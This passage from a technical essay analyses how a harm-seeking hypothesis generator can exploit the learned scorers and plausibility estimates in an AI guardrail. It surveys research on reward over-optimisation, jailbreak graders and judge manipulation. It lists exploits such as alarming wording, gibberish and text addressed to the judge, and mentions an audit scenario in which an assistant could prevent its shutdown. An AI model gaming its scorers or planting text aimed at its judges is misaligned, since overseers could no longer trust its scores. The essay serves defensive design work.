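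The share of flags that are right then depends on what the generator learns. If it learns to describe real hazards, so that 10% of its hypotheses are truly harmful, 91% of the flags are right. If it learns a style of text that the scorer wrongly flags 20% of the time, and real harms stay as rare as before, fewer than one flag in 200 is right. The second path looks easier, because the generator can write frightening sentences without knowing anything about pumps. It also gets most of its early reward from false flags, which outnumber true ones by ten to one at the start.

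### Five kinds of exploit

The table gives invented examples for the proposal to update the town's pumps.

| Kind | Hypothesis | Why the score may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming vocabulary | "The update triggers a purge that kills everything living in the pipes" (a routine disinfection) | In the training texts, such words mostly came with real harm |
| Meaningless text | "Valve toxin the the collapse update casualties under" | The scorer has no basis for a low score, and a middling one beats the near-zero score of an honest harmless hypothesis |
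| Harm without a mechanism | "Installing the update will kill hundreds of people" | The text states the very thing the scorer has to estimate |
| Vague threat | "Something is wrong with this update, and the town will regret it" | It contains no detail that could count against it |
| Text addressed to the judge | A harmless account of the update, then a note that safety reviewers have already given it the highest harm rating | The scorer receives the hypothesis and its own instructions as one stream of text |

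Harm without a mechanism is an odd case, because the scorer isn't wrong about it. If it is true that the update will kill hundreds of people, then the probability of harm is 1. The trouble lies in the search target. For any statement h,

P(h | x, D) × P(harm | x, h, D) = P(h and harm | x, D) ≤ P(harm | x, D)

and the bare statement "this action does serious harm" reaches that upper limit. So if such statements count as hypotheses, no other hypothesis can have a larger product, even when the posteriors and the harm scores are perfect. A guardrail that then looks only at the winner's harm probability would get 1 and block every action. The theorem about the largest product escapes this because it covers only complete theories. A generator that writes short stories needs a rule that a hypothesis must describe the world and leave the outcome for the scorer to judge. Vague threats are a milder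 version of the same thing, since "something is wrong" is true in every world where anything specific is wrong.

### How far one can optimise against a learned score

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models for chatbots. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

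They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves downward afterwards. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it remained accurate for values up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would have flattened the gold curve without turning it downward. Larger proxy models had a smaller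 β. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons, and the optimised model may diverge from the original by at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

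√min(log M, K)

They proved this for a simplified setting where answers have independent, normally distributed rewards. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though a plain log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy.

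The rule implies that adding labels is an inefficient way to fix a harm scorer. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimising. If the rule holds literally, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of labels to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Labels for a harm scorer are also unusually hard to get, because someone has to judge what an action would do in a largely hypothetical world.

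A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. On 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 correct answers wrong and corrected only 4, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and filled up with citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A hypothesis generator could easily use frightening words in the same way to raise its harm score.

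A scorer that reasons better may not solve the problem, because such evaluators are not always harder to over-optimise, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Two classifiers, one of them exploited

A classifier that rewards a generator for producing something bad is a closer parallel to a harm scorer than a reward model, which rates how good an answer is. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the language model GPT-2-large to write prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. They ran the experiment with two classifiers of falsehood and compared what the generator learned.

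The researchers trained one classifier on data from CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. For the other, they built a new dataset, CommonClaim, from 20,000 statements generated by GPT-3. Contractors labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither.

The generator trained against the CREAK classifier learned to score well without any apparent tendency to elicit false statements. The classifier labeled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, compared with 95% of those elicited by the trained prompts, but the latter were mostly toxic or violent text that made no claim. With the CommonClaim classifier, the share labeled false rose from 30% to 74%, and the prompts elicited statements about American politics on themes familiar from misinformation. However, the 74% also comes from the classifier used in training,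 and many of the printed examples are garbled, so this generator may also have partly exploited its classifier.

The "neither" label probably explains much of the difference. A classifier with only two labels must label a violent rant true or false, and a generator can exploit the error either way. A harm scorer could also have a third label, for texts that aren't hypotheses. It could then give that label to gibberish, vague threats and bare assertions of harm instead of scoring them in the middle of the scale.

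The CommonClaim classifier held up better under optimisation than the CREAK classifier but did worse on held-out examples, so ordinary validation would have favoured the wrong one. The CREAK classifier correctly labelled 78% of true claims and 75% of false ones. The CommonClaim classifier correctly labelled 90% of true statements, but only 44% of false ones and 19% of "neither" ones. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since three labels are harder to get right than two.

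Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the contractors with ChatGPT, whose labels matched theirs on about 54% of the statements. The resulting classifier kept all three labels but seemed as easy to exploit as the CREAK classifier, which suggests that a third label helps little when the labels are poor.

### Graders that give credit for nothing

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks with automatic graders, many of which count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared nine graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases rated answers 0.484 too high on average. GPT-4, given a widely used prompt for rating harmfulness, rated them 0.208 too high.

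Many of the overrated answers were willing but useless. Jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer also tend to make it less capable, so the answer may be vague or incoherent. The harm scorer's equivalent is a hypothesis that threatens a great deal and describes nothing. Souly and colleagues' own grader, StrongREJECT, uses the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

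where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores zero however willing it is. With this formula, the average error was only 0.012. A harm scorer could borrow the multiplication, for instance by giving zero to any hypothesis that names no route from the action to the harm. The "convincing" part transfers less well, since a false story can be very convincing.

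*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six grading methods on the same underlying model and found that StrongREJECT and another method that splits the judgement into parts agreed well with human labels. All six became less precise on ambiguous answers that weren't refusals, which are the sort of borderline text a generator would learn to write.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests a grader when a search selects the chatbot answers it scores. The study ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots and used a version of StrongREJECT to flag harmful answers. People checked 6,642 of the flagged answers and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. In the 2024 comparison, the same version of the grader had slightly underrated harm on average.

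The attack that benefited most from false flags was a form of best-of-n that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but after correction for false flags it was the weakest. It never trained on the grader's mistakes, but it tried enough variations to hit some of them by chance. In attacks that improve their prompts step by step, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the optimisation went on.

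The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. This result overstates how bad these judges are in general, because every answer in the selection had already got past one grader, which removed the easy cases. But it is the relevant test for a harm-seeking search, because the generator's proposals will also have been selected for high scores.

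### Changing the style and keeping the content

One way to test whether alarming words raise harm scores is to change only a text's tone. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed sentences to 600 chatbot answers, half of them harmful and half refusals, and gave them to eight judges. Three of the sentences made a refusal sound dangerous, for example by mentioning weapons and violence. These three changed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts of any judge built on a language model. A judge that only matched keywords was wrong about every refusal that opened by announcing the requested information.

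Reassuring sentences had a larger effect. A token refusal placed before a harmful answer changed 19.9% of the correct verdicts from the judge GPT-4o-mini, and a line about a university course changed 12.3% of those from Llama Guard 4, a moderation model. None of the sentences had much effect on another moderation model's verdicts.

This is mildly encouraging for harm scorers, because a harm-seeking generator has to push scores up, which seems to be harder than pushing them down. But Zhou and colleagues wrote their sentences by hand and did not optimise them. If every new wording had an independent 2% chance of getting a falsely high score, a generator that tried 100 of them would succeed at least once 87% of the time. A refusal is also much easier to recognise as harmless than a story about water pumps.

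One result suggests that alarming language raises harm scores. When harmful answers ended with a warning that the information was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 changed 16 verdicts from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe. The new verdicts were correct, but the answers were otherwise unchanged, so the warning caused the changes.

As far as this test can show, better instructions help against the token refusal but not against the alarming sentences. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content cut the token refusal's effect from 19.9% to 1.7%. The error rates for the three alarming sentences went from 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% to 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.1%. These changes reflect only a handful of answers, but they show no overall improvement. Instructions also affect overall scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording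 a single judge's prompt moved the measured share of harmful answers by as much as 24.2 percentage points. A blocking threshold that suits one wording may therefore be much too high or too low for another.

An earlier study, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), had a language model rewrite answers in the style of a story. One judge then missed 36% of the harmful answers instead of 12%. Another, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged 18% of the safe answers instead of 12%, a difference of only three answers out of 50. Adding a request for a "safe" verdict barely affected four specialised judges, but adding harmless text before and after the harmful answer made one of them miss every harmful answer. The study tested only attempts to lower the score, so it remains unknown whether a request for a high score would work on a harm scorer.

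### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

The most common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several separately trained scorers. This would work extremely well if the scorers' mistakes were independent. With five scorers like the one in the base-rate example, counting a hypothesis as harmful only if all five flag it would cut the chance of a false flag from one in 100 to one in 10 billion, while still catching 77% of the real harms.

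But suppose that half of each scorer's false flags fall on texts that all five scorers wrongly flag. Then the false-flag rate can't drop below 0.5%, however many scorers of the same kind are added. Only about 13% of the flagged hypotheses would be truly harmful, compared with 8.7% for a single scorer. Training a generator against the ensemble would also push it toward these shared mistakes, since they are the only ones still rewarded.

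*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because all the members share some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Designs that need less compute share most of one network between the members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with a common core and several output layers, and models made by averaging the parameters of several scorers. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' result, we should expect less protection the more the members share.

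Each of Casper and colleagues' classifiers was an ensemble of five, but the generator still exploited the CREAK classifier. Mixing judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. On some requests, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges had failed independently, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Agreement between scorers is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis describes real harm, especially if the generator has trained against all of them.

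### Low scores and no scores

A pessimistic scorer reports the low end of its range of uncertainty, such as the lowest score in an ensemble. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that a model trained on a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where one trained on the most likely estimate fails, provided the training data cover the right kinds of answers. For a harm scorer, the data would need to include labelled examples of hypotheses much like the real hazards, which are the examples a developer is least likely to have.

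Pessimism is cautious when the reward is a chatbot's, but in a harm-seeking search the reward is harm, so a low estimate risks missing a real danger. Suppose four scorers with general training give the pump fault 0.1, and a fifth, trained on engineering records, gives it 0.4. Taking the lowest score discards the only expert estimate. A developer could use the lowest score to train the generator and the highest to decide whether to block. But a generator that earned little for the pump fault in training will seldom propose it, so the guardrail will rarely have the chance to score it.

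A gentler option is for the scorer to give no score when a text is too unlike its training data. This should deal with most gibberish, but it depends on the scorer having low confidence on unfamiliar text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which guard models were overconfident, and more so under jailbreak attacks.

The developer must also decide how much reward the generator gets when the scorer abstains. A high reward trains the generator to write strange texts. With no reward, it sticks to familiar dangers and may miss a real one that looks unfamiliar to the scorer, such as a fault in a type of pump that nobody has tested. The best compromise is probably to give no reward and send the text to a person to label, but this takes time and money for every odd sentence, and the generator will write a great many of them early in training.

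## How contrived stories pass for plausible ones

The sabotage plots in the water-pump example would do real harm if true, so even a harm scorer that no generator could fool would give them high scores. Only the plausibility estimate keeps them away from the guardrail. In that example the estimate was the exact posterior, which no real system can compute, so a developer has to use a substitute. This could be the probability that a language model assigns to the hypothesis's text, or a model's answer when asked how likely the hypothesis is. These substitutes overrate some contrived hypotheses, and the reward trains the generator to favour them.

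### What the probability of a text measures

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each word, given the words before it, and the probability that the text ends after the last word (*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, 2026). A text therefore tends to get a lower probability if it is long or uses unusual words, whether or not it is true.

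The invented sentence "The update will poison the town's water" has 7 words. A second invented sentence, "The update's new pressure controller stalls the older pumps whenever their inlet valves close", has 14, some of them technical. If the words have an average probability of 1 in 10 in the first sentence and 1 in 20 in the second, the first sentence is about 160 billion times more probable, although the pump fault had a posterior of 0.06 and all the sabotage plots together had 0.001. Developers are tempted to flatten the plausibility term when gaps are this large, but that also weakens the penalty on contrived stories.

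Another fix is to correct for length by using the average probability per word, but this rewards padding. If the generator adds 20 easily predicted words to the poisoning sentence, each with a probability of 1 in 5, the average rises from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 6. The extra words make the story more specific, so they can't make it more likely to be true, but they raise its plausibility score.

Sentence probability has a deeper problem than length. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) models it as a mixture of how likely someone is to express the sentence's message and whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. In one of the paper's examples, the language model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons.

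A language model learns from what people wrote down, and how likely people are to write something is a poor guide to how likely it is to be true. Water pumps run normally almost every night and hardly anyone writes about it, whereas one plot to poison a reservoir would appear in newspapers for weeks and in thrillers for years.

In tests on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, Hu and colleagues confirmed that raw probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the two sentences in a pair mean nearly the same thing. This suggests comparing only hypotheses that differ in a single detail, though a model can still assign a higher probability to the impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 language models on pairs of sentences that differed by one word. In the hardest pairs, one sentence described something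 unlikely ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the other something impossible ("by the brake"). No model did better than chance on these pairs, and some preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

The word "brake" seems to benefit from its association with cars. Poison, saboteurs and water supplies likewise often appear together in print, while a true hypothesis may connect things that nobody has mentioned together, such as a pump and a change to the clocks. Michaelov and colleagues tested only models without chat training, and their impossible sentences all had an inanimate object doing something only a living being can do. The models did much better when the possible event was also typical, but a guardrail needs the least help with typical events.

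An older result suggests the same for rare events. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a 2003 study in which Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata compared how often word pairs appeared on the web with how plausible people judged them to be. The correlation was 0.6 for common pairs and close to zero for uncommon ones.

### Why detail persuades

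A developer can ask a model how likely a hypothesis is instead of using text probabilities. Any current chatbot can reject an absurd claim, such as that brakes write parking tickets. But people make a well-known mistake when they judge likelihood, and models sometimes make it too.

In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general,

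P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy, and they also found it in predictions of disasters. People judged a flood that drowns over 1,000 people to be more probable when it was caused by an earthquake in California than when it could happen anywhere in North America, from any cause. The earthquake makes the flood easier to believe because it explains it, but adding that detail makes the story less probable.

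*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on two versions of a question about whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The second option can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original version and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited version, where it gave the right answer an average probability of under 3%. The most likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to a famous puzzle and not the rule behind it.

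*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the puzzle in the other direction. Its version says that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. This makes the question trivial, but OpenAI's model o1 carried over reasoning from the original. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that the models it tested often chose the more compelling but less probable answer, and sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. Newer models probably do better on the original Linda puzzle, but Jev's results are a reason not to treat a correct answer there as evidence of how a model will handle new stories.

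When probabilities are exact, a harm-seeking generator never gains by embellishing a story, because adding a detail cannot raise the product of the story's posterior and harm probability. But if the plausibility estimate is subject to the conjunction fallacy and rises when details make a story more coherent, each well-chosen detail earns more reward, and training produces longer and more elaborate plots.

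A sabotage plot might have eight steps, in which someone bribes an engineer at the pump supplier, the engineer hides a command in the update, the reviewers miss it, and so on. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have, the probability of the whole plot is 0.7^8, or just under 6%. With sixteen such steps, it would be about 0.3%. A reader might easily judge the eight-step plot more likely than not, because no single step sounds far-fetched.

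### Hypotheses that fit all past data

Some contrived hypotheses have no weak step. Suppose the pumps have run without trouble for ten years, and the generator proposes that they have a fault that appears only tonight, when the agent installs the update. Every past observation is exactly as probable under this hypothesis as under the hypothesis that the pumps work as tested, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other, however long the records are.

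The genuine pump fault also fits all the records, because nobody has tried the update on that type of pump. Rejecting every hypothesis that past data can't test would make a guardrail miss the hazards it is meant to find.

A less contrived fault would strike at random, on one night in 5,000. It would leave ten years of clean records about 48% of the time, so the records barely count against it, but the risk tonight would be only 0.0002. The contrived fault puts all of the risk on tonight, the one night with no records.

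The standard way to handle this is to give more complex hypotheses lower priors. Bengio proposes a prior that halves for every extra bit of description. If "only tonight" takes 20 extra bits, its prior is lower by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, and its posterior in the water-pump example would be about 0.0000009.

The result then depends on the language used for the description. Picking out one night from ten years takes about 12 bits, so 20 bits for the whole exception is reasonable. But a language with a short word for "tonight" could express the exception in 3 bits. The penalty would then be only a factor of 8, and the hypothesis would have a posterior of about 0.1 and outrank the real pump fault. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other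 things if they are blue. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word that needs a date in its definition.

Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data, the choice of language therefore stops mattering. But a translator can easily take thousands of bits, while the dispute over "tonight" concerns only 20, and no amount of past data will settle it.

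A developer who uses a reference model's text probability as the prior has chosen a description language, perhaps without noticing. A text with probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits, so the model's probabilities define a code in which familiar stories have short encodings. In his essay, Bengio welcomes a similar effect, where a theory that people already know can be specified by citing it, like an entry in an encyclopedia, whereas a new theory has to be written out. Citing one article out of a million takes about 20 bits.

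But encyclopedias also have articles on poisoning plots, and none on an untested fault in this town's pumps. Bengio expects the data to eliminate bad human theories, including conspiracy theories. That should work for theories that contradict the evidence, but the data can't rule out a plot that leaves no trace before tonight.

### Searching for likely accidents

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles in simulation faced a version of this problem years ago. An oncoming car can almost always swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it, so a search rewarded only for collisions will find useless ones. *Dynasto* (2026) describes it as reward hacking when adversarial drivers trained by reinforcement learning cause crashes through unrealistic, overly aggressive manoeuvres. To prevent this, it uses a reward that accounts for whether a crash is valid.

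Adaptive stress testing puts the probability of the disturbances into the reward. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, a learning agent controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step, log p(x | s), the log probability of the disturbance x in the current state s
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed
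- at the end, a deduction equal to the miss distance if it did not

The first part sums to the log probability of the whole sequence, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. If the bonus is large enough, the best strategy is to find the most probable sequence that ends in failure. This again maximizes the product of posterior and harm probability, for the special case where harm is either certain or impossible.

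The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. The probabilities came from a statistical model of radar data covering the whole of US airspace, which is far better than anything a hypothesis generator would have. Even so, some of the failures involved a pilot suddenly accelerating towards the other aircraft, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues judged these to be rarer than their model predicted. Real pilots get a traffic alert before that point, and the simulator left out the effect of those alerts.

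A later application, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), found more and likelier failures than the baseline methods did. But putting the likelihood in the reward doesn't guarantee likely failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's software by adding errors to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. The paper compared adaptive stress testing with a diffusion model trained to sample failures in proportion to their probability, the vehicle-testing equivalent of sampling hypotheses "given harm".

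| Method | Simulated drives | Share ending in a collision | Average log probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion sampler | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with a fraction of the computation, but they were far less probable and nearly all of one kind. Their log probability was lower by about 1,380, a factor of roughly 10^600 in probability density, though the comparison is rough because the drives differ in length.

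The reward weights explain part of this. In preliminary runs of adaptive stress testing, lowering the penalty for a drive without a collision from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log probability from −5,360 to −2,124 and cut the share of drives that ended in a collision from 96% to 72%. A developer who judged the search by how often it found collisions would have chosen the larger penalty and got more contrived accidents.

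Warner and colleagues also defined "probable" using a bell curve based on how accurate the sensors are required to be, because measuring real sensor noise is expensive. Someone always has to supply such a distribution. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which describes the method for ships, notes that "disturbances" is a very broad term and needs specifying. This is possible in a simulator because it lists everything that can vary, but no such list exists for hypotheses about the world.

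### Making an artificial situation look real

Searches for bad behaviour in language models also have to stay realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Petri is an automated auditor that invents situations to see how another model behaves in them. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's situations pass for real ones. They showed a language model a record of an audit beside a record of real use and asked it to judge which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit, so an audit indistinguishable from real use would be picked about half the time.

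In the main test, a coding assistant had to repair a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Across 50 audits, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The judge also described the situation as "too clean" less often.

The real code made the impossible test look more authentic without making a user any more likely to set one. This is progress for an auditor but a warning for anyone building a guardrail. A generator could raise its plausibility score in the same way by filling a sabotage plot with the town's actual pump models and the supplier's staff.

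Real material helped much less when the situation itself was extraordinary. In one scenario, the assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With real resources, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. This is partly reassuring, since the judge did hold an unlikely premise against the audit. However, the detail that helped most is just what a generator can supply for nothing. (The comparison sets contained only 25 to 30 real records, so the exact percentages depend heavily on which ones Kissane and colleagues picked.)

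Transluce, a non-profit research lab, separates the two probabilities more clearly. In 2025 it introduced the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often a model's answers to a given prompt show a certain behaviour. According to the lab's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound to train agents to write realistic prompts, and they found ordinary-sounding ones that led models to encourage self-harm.

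The bound solves a practical problem. If a behaviour appears in one answer out of 10,000, a search that samples a few answers per prompt nearly always gets a reward of zero and learns nothing. So a second model proposes answers that do show the behaviour, and the search measures how probable they are under the target model. The standard inequality for this is

log P(behaviour | prompt) ≥ average of [log p(answer | prompt) + log score(answer) − log q(answer)]

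where p is the target model, q the proposal model, and the average runs over answers from q. If q always writes the same answer, with a perfect score, and the target would give that answer once in 10,000 tries, then the behaviour's probability is at least one in 10,000. A prompt that doubles this figure earns more reward, even though nobody has yet seen the target misbehave.

In the guardrail's terms, this bounds the probability of harm if the hypothesis is true, but not the probability of the hypothesis itself. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann acknowledges this gap in the methods, which find situations that might bring out a behaviour but don't estimate how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

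The lab's later catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It lists over 1,300 patterns of odd or dangerous behaviour and estimates how often each one occurs by asking the same questions many times. Some appear in 1% of answers and others in almost all, but these are rates per prompt, and the catalogue doesn't estimate how many users would send the prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) goes further by fixing a distribution over prompts and estimating the probability of severe behaviour under it. Its estimates agreed closely with plain random sampling wherever the behaviour was common enough to compare the two, but they hold only for the distribution the researchers chose.

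*BLOOM-WILT* describes a method for auditing language models that brought out more bad behaviour than its baseline in 30 of 32 settings, without making the target's answers any less probable than the baseline's. This constraint is meaningful because the event being audited is a model writing a text, so the model's probability for the text is the probability of the event. A guardrail lacks this advantage when the event is a pump stalling, because the probability of a sentence describing the stall is only a proxy for the probability of the stall.

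### Making contrivance expensive

One remedy for persuasive detail is to score a story step by step. The estimator gives a probability for the first step, then for the second given the first, and so on, and the system multiplies them. This rules out the conjunction fallacy by construction, since an extra step can never raise the product. (*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) makes the same point in general form: no Bayesian model can commit the fallacy.)

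Multiplying also compounds errors. If the estimator gives each of the eight steps in the sabotage plot 80% instead of 70%, the result is 17% instead of 6%. The generator also shouldn't decide what counts as a step, because it could merge four steps into one smooth sentence that the estimator rates at 70%, replacing a factor of 0.24 with one of 0.7. A separate component has to divide the story into steps and look for unstated assumptions, preferably together with the independent estimators discussed later.

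Step-by-step scoring can also be too harsh, because it scores one exact route to the harm when there may be hundreds. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem by searching for general categories of questions, because real users would rarely type the exact strings that optimisation finds. A hypothesis generator could likewise aim for the most general statement that still explains how the harm would happen. For example, "The update stalls a type of pump that nobody tested" has about the right level of detail, and anything vaguer would leave out the mechanism.

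Penalizing long descriptions deals with exceptions such as "only tonight", provided the developer fixes the description language before training starts and gives it no short way to refer to the moment of the action. Banning such exceptions outright would go too far, because some real faults do appear on one date only, as happened on 1 January 2000 with programs that stored years as two digits. The date of such a fault follows from its mechanism. For example, "The control software's security certificate expires at midnight" explains why tonight is special, so the date adds almost nothing to the description's length, and an engineer can check the certificate in a minute.

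The third option is to ground the generator in real documents. *Txt2Sce* (2025) turns written reports into test scenarios for self-driving software, then alters them to produce more. The original scenarios are based on reported events, but the alterations are not, so a generator that changes one detail at a time can eventually produce a scenario very unlike anything that has happened. Adding another road user to a scene also made failures significantly more likely. Scenes with two other road users accounted for 62.5% of the collisions, although there were only about half as many of them as scenes with one.

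Documents help more if they are used as evidence rather than background detail. A document supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely to exist if the hypothesis were false. The manual for the town's pumps exists whether or not anyone plans to poison the water, so quoting it should not make the plot more plausible. A maintenance log showing that the same type of pump stalled after an earlier update should make it much more plausible.

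### True warnings that sound contrived

All these remedies penalise stories that need many things to go wrong at once, but real disasters often happen that way. The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board, would have sounded contrived if anyone had described it in advance. A single controller was handling two workstations while the main telephone system was out of service for maintenance. He told one crew to descend at almost the same moment as its collision avoidance system instructed it to climb, and the crew followed the controller.

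The simulations of ACAS X fit the same pattern. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues rarely found a near-collision with a single cause. Several of theirs needed a pilot to begin by manoeuvring against the system's instruction, which they considered very rare in practice. Judges of realism seem to share this bias against the unusual. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, the judge rated the harmful ones as the least realistic, although real users had written all of them. (A judge from another developer showed less of this bias.)

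Contrived stories can seem plausible partly because, in hindsight, people remember the one that came true and forget the rest. Any exact sequence of events is improbable, even on an ordinary day. The relevant probability for a guardrail is the total across all the ways two aircraft could end up in the same place, which was always larger than the probability of the particular way it happened.

A cutoff on individual stories ignores their combined probability. Suppose there are 2,000 separate ways for an action to end in disaster, each with a posterior of one in 100,000, for a total risk of 2%. If the guardrail discards every hypothesis with a posterior below one in 10,000, it discards all 2,000 and detects no danger. Grouping the stories by mechanism before applying the cutoff would keep some of them, if someone can identify the mechanisms. Lowering the cutoff would also keep them, but it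 would let in every other equally improbable story, and a text generator can write those faster than anyone can read them.

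## Disasters that the proposed action does not cause

A hypothesis can be plausible and correctly scored as harmful, yet unrelated to the proposed action. Suppose the generator suggests that an old water main under the town's high street will burst tonight and flood the houses nearby. The town's mains are in poor condition, so the hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1, and if it is true, the probability of serious harm is 0.9. The product is 0.09, nearly four times the pump fault's 0.024. The search therefore returns the burst-main hypothesis and the guardrail blocks the software update, even though blocking it does not protect the houses.

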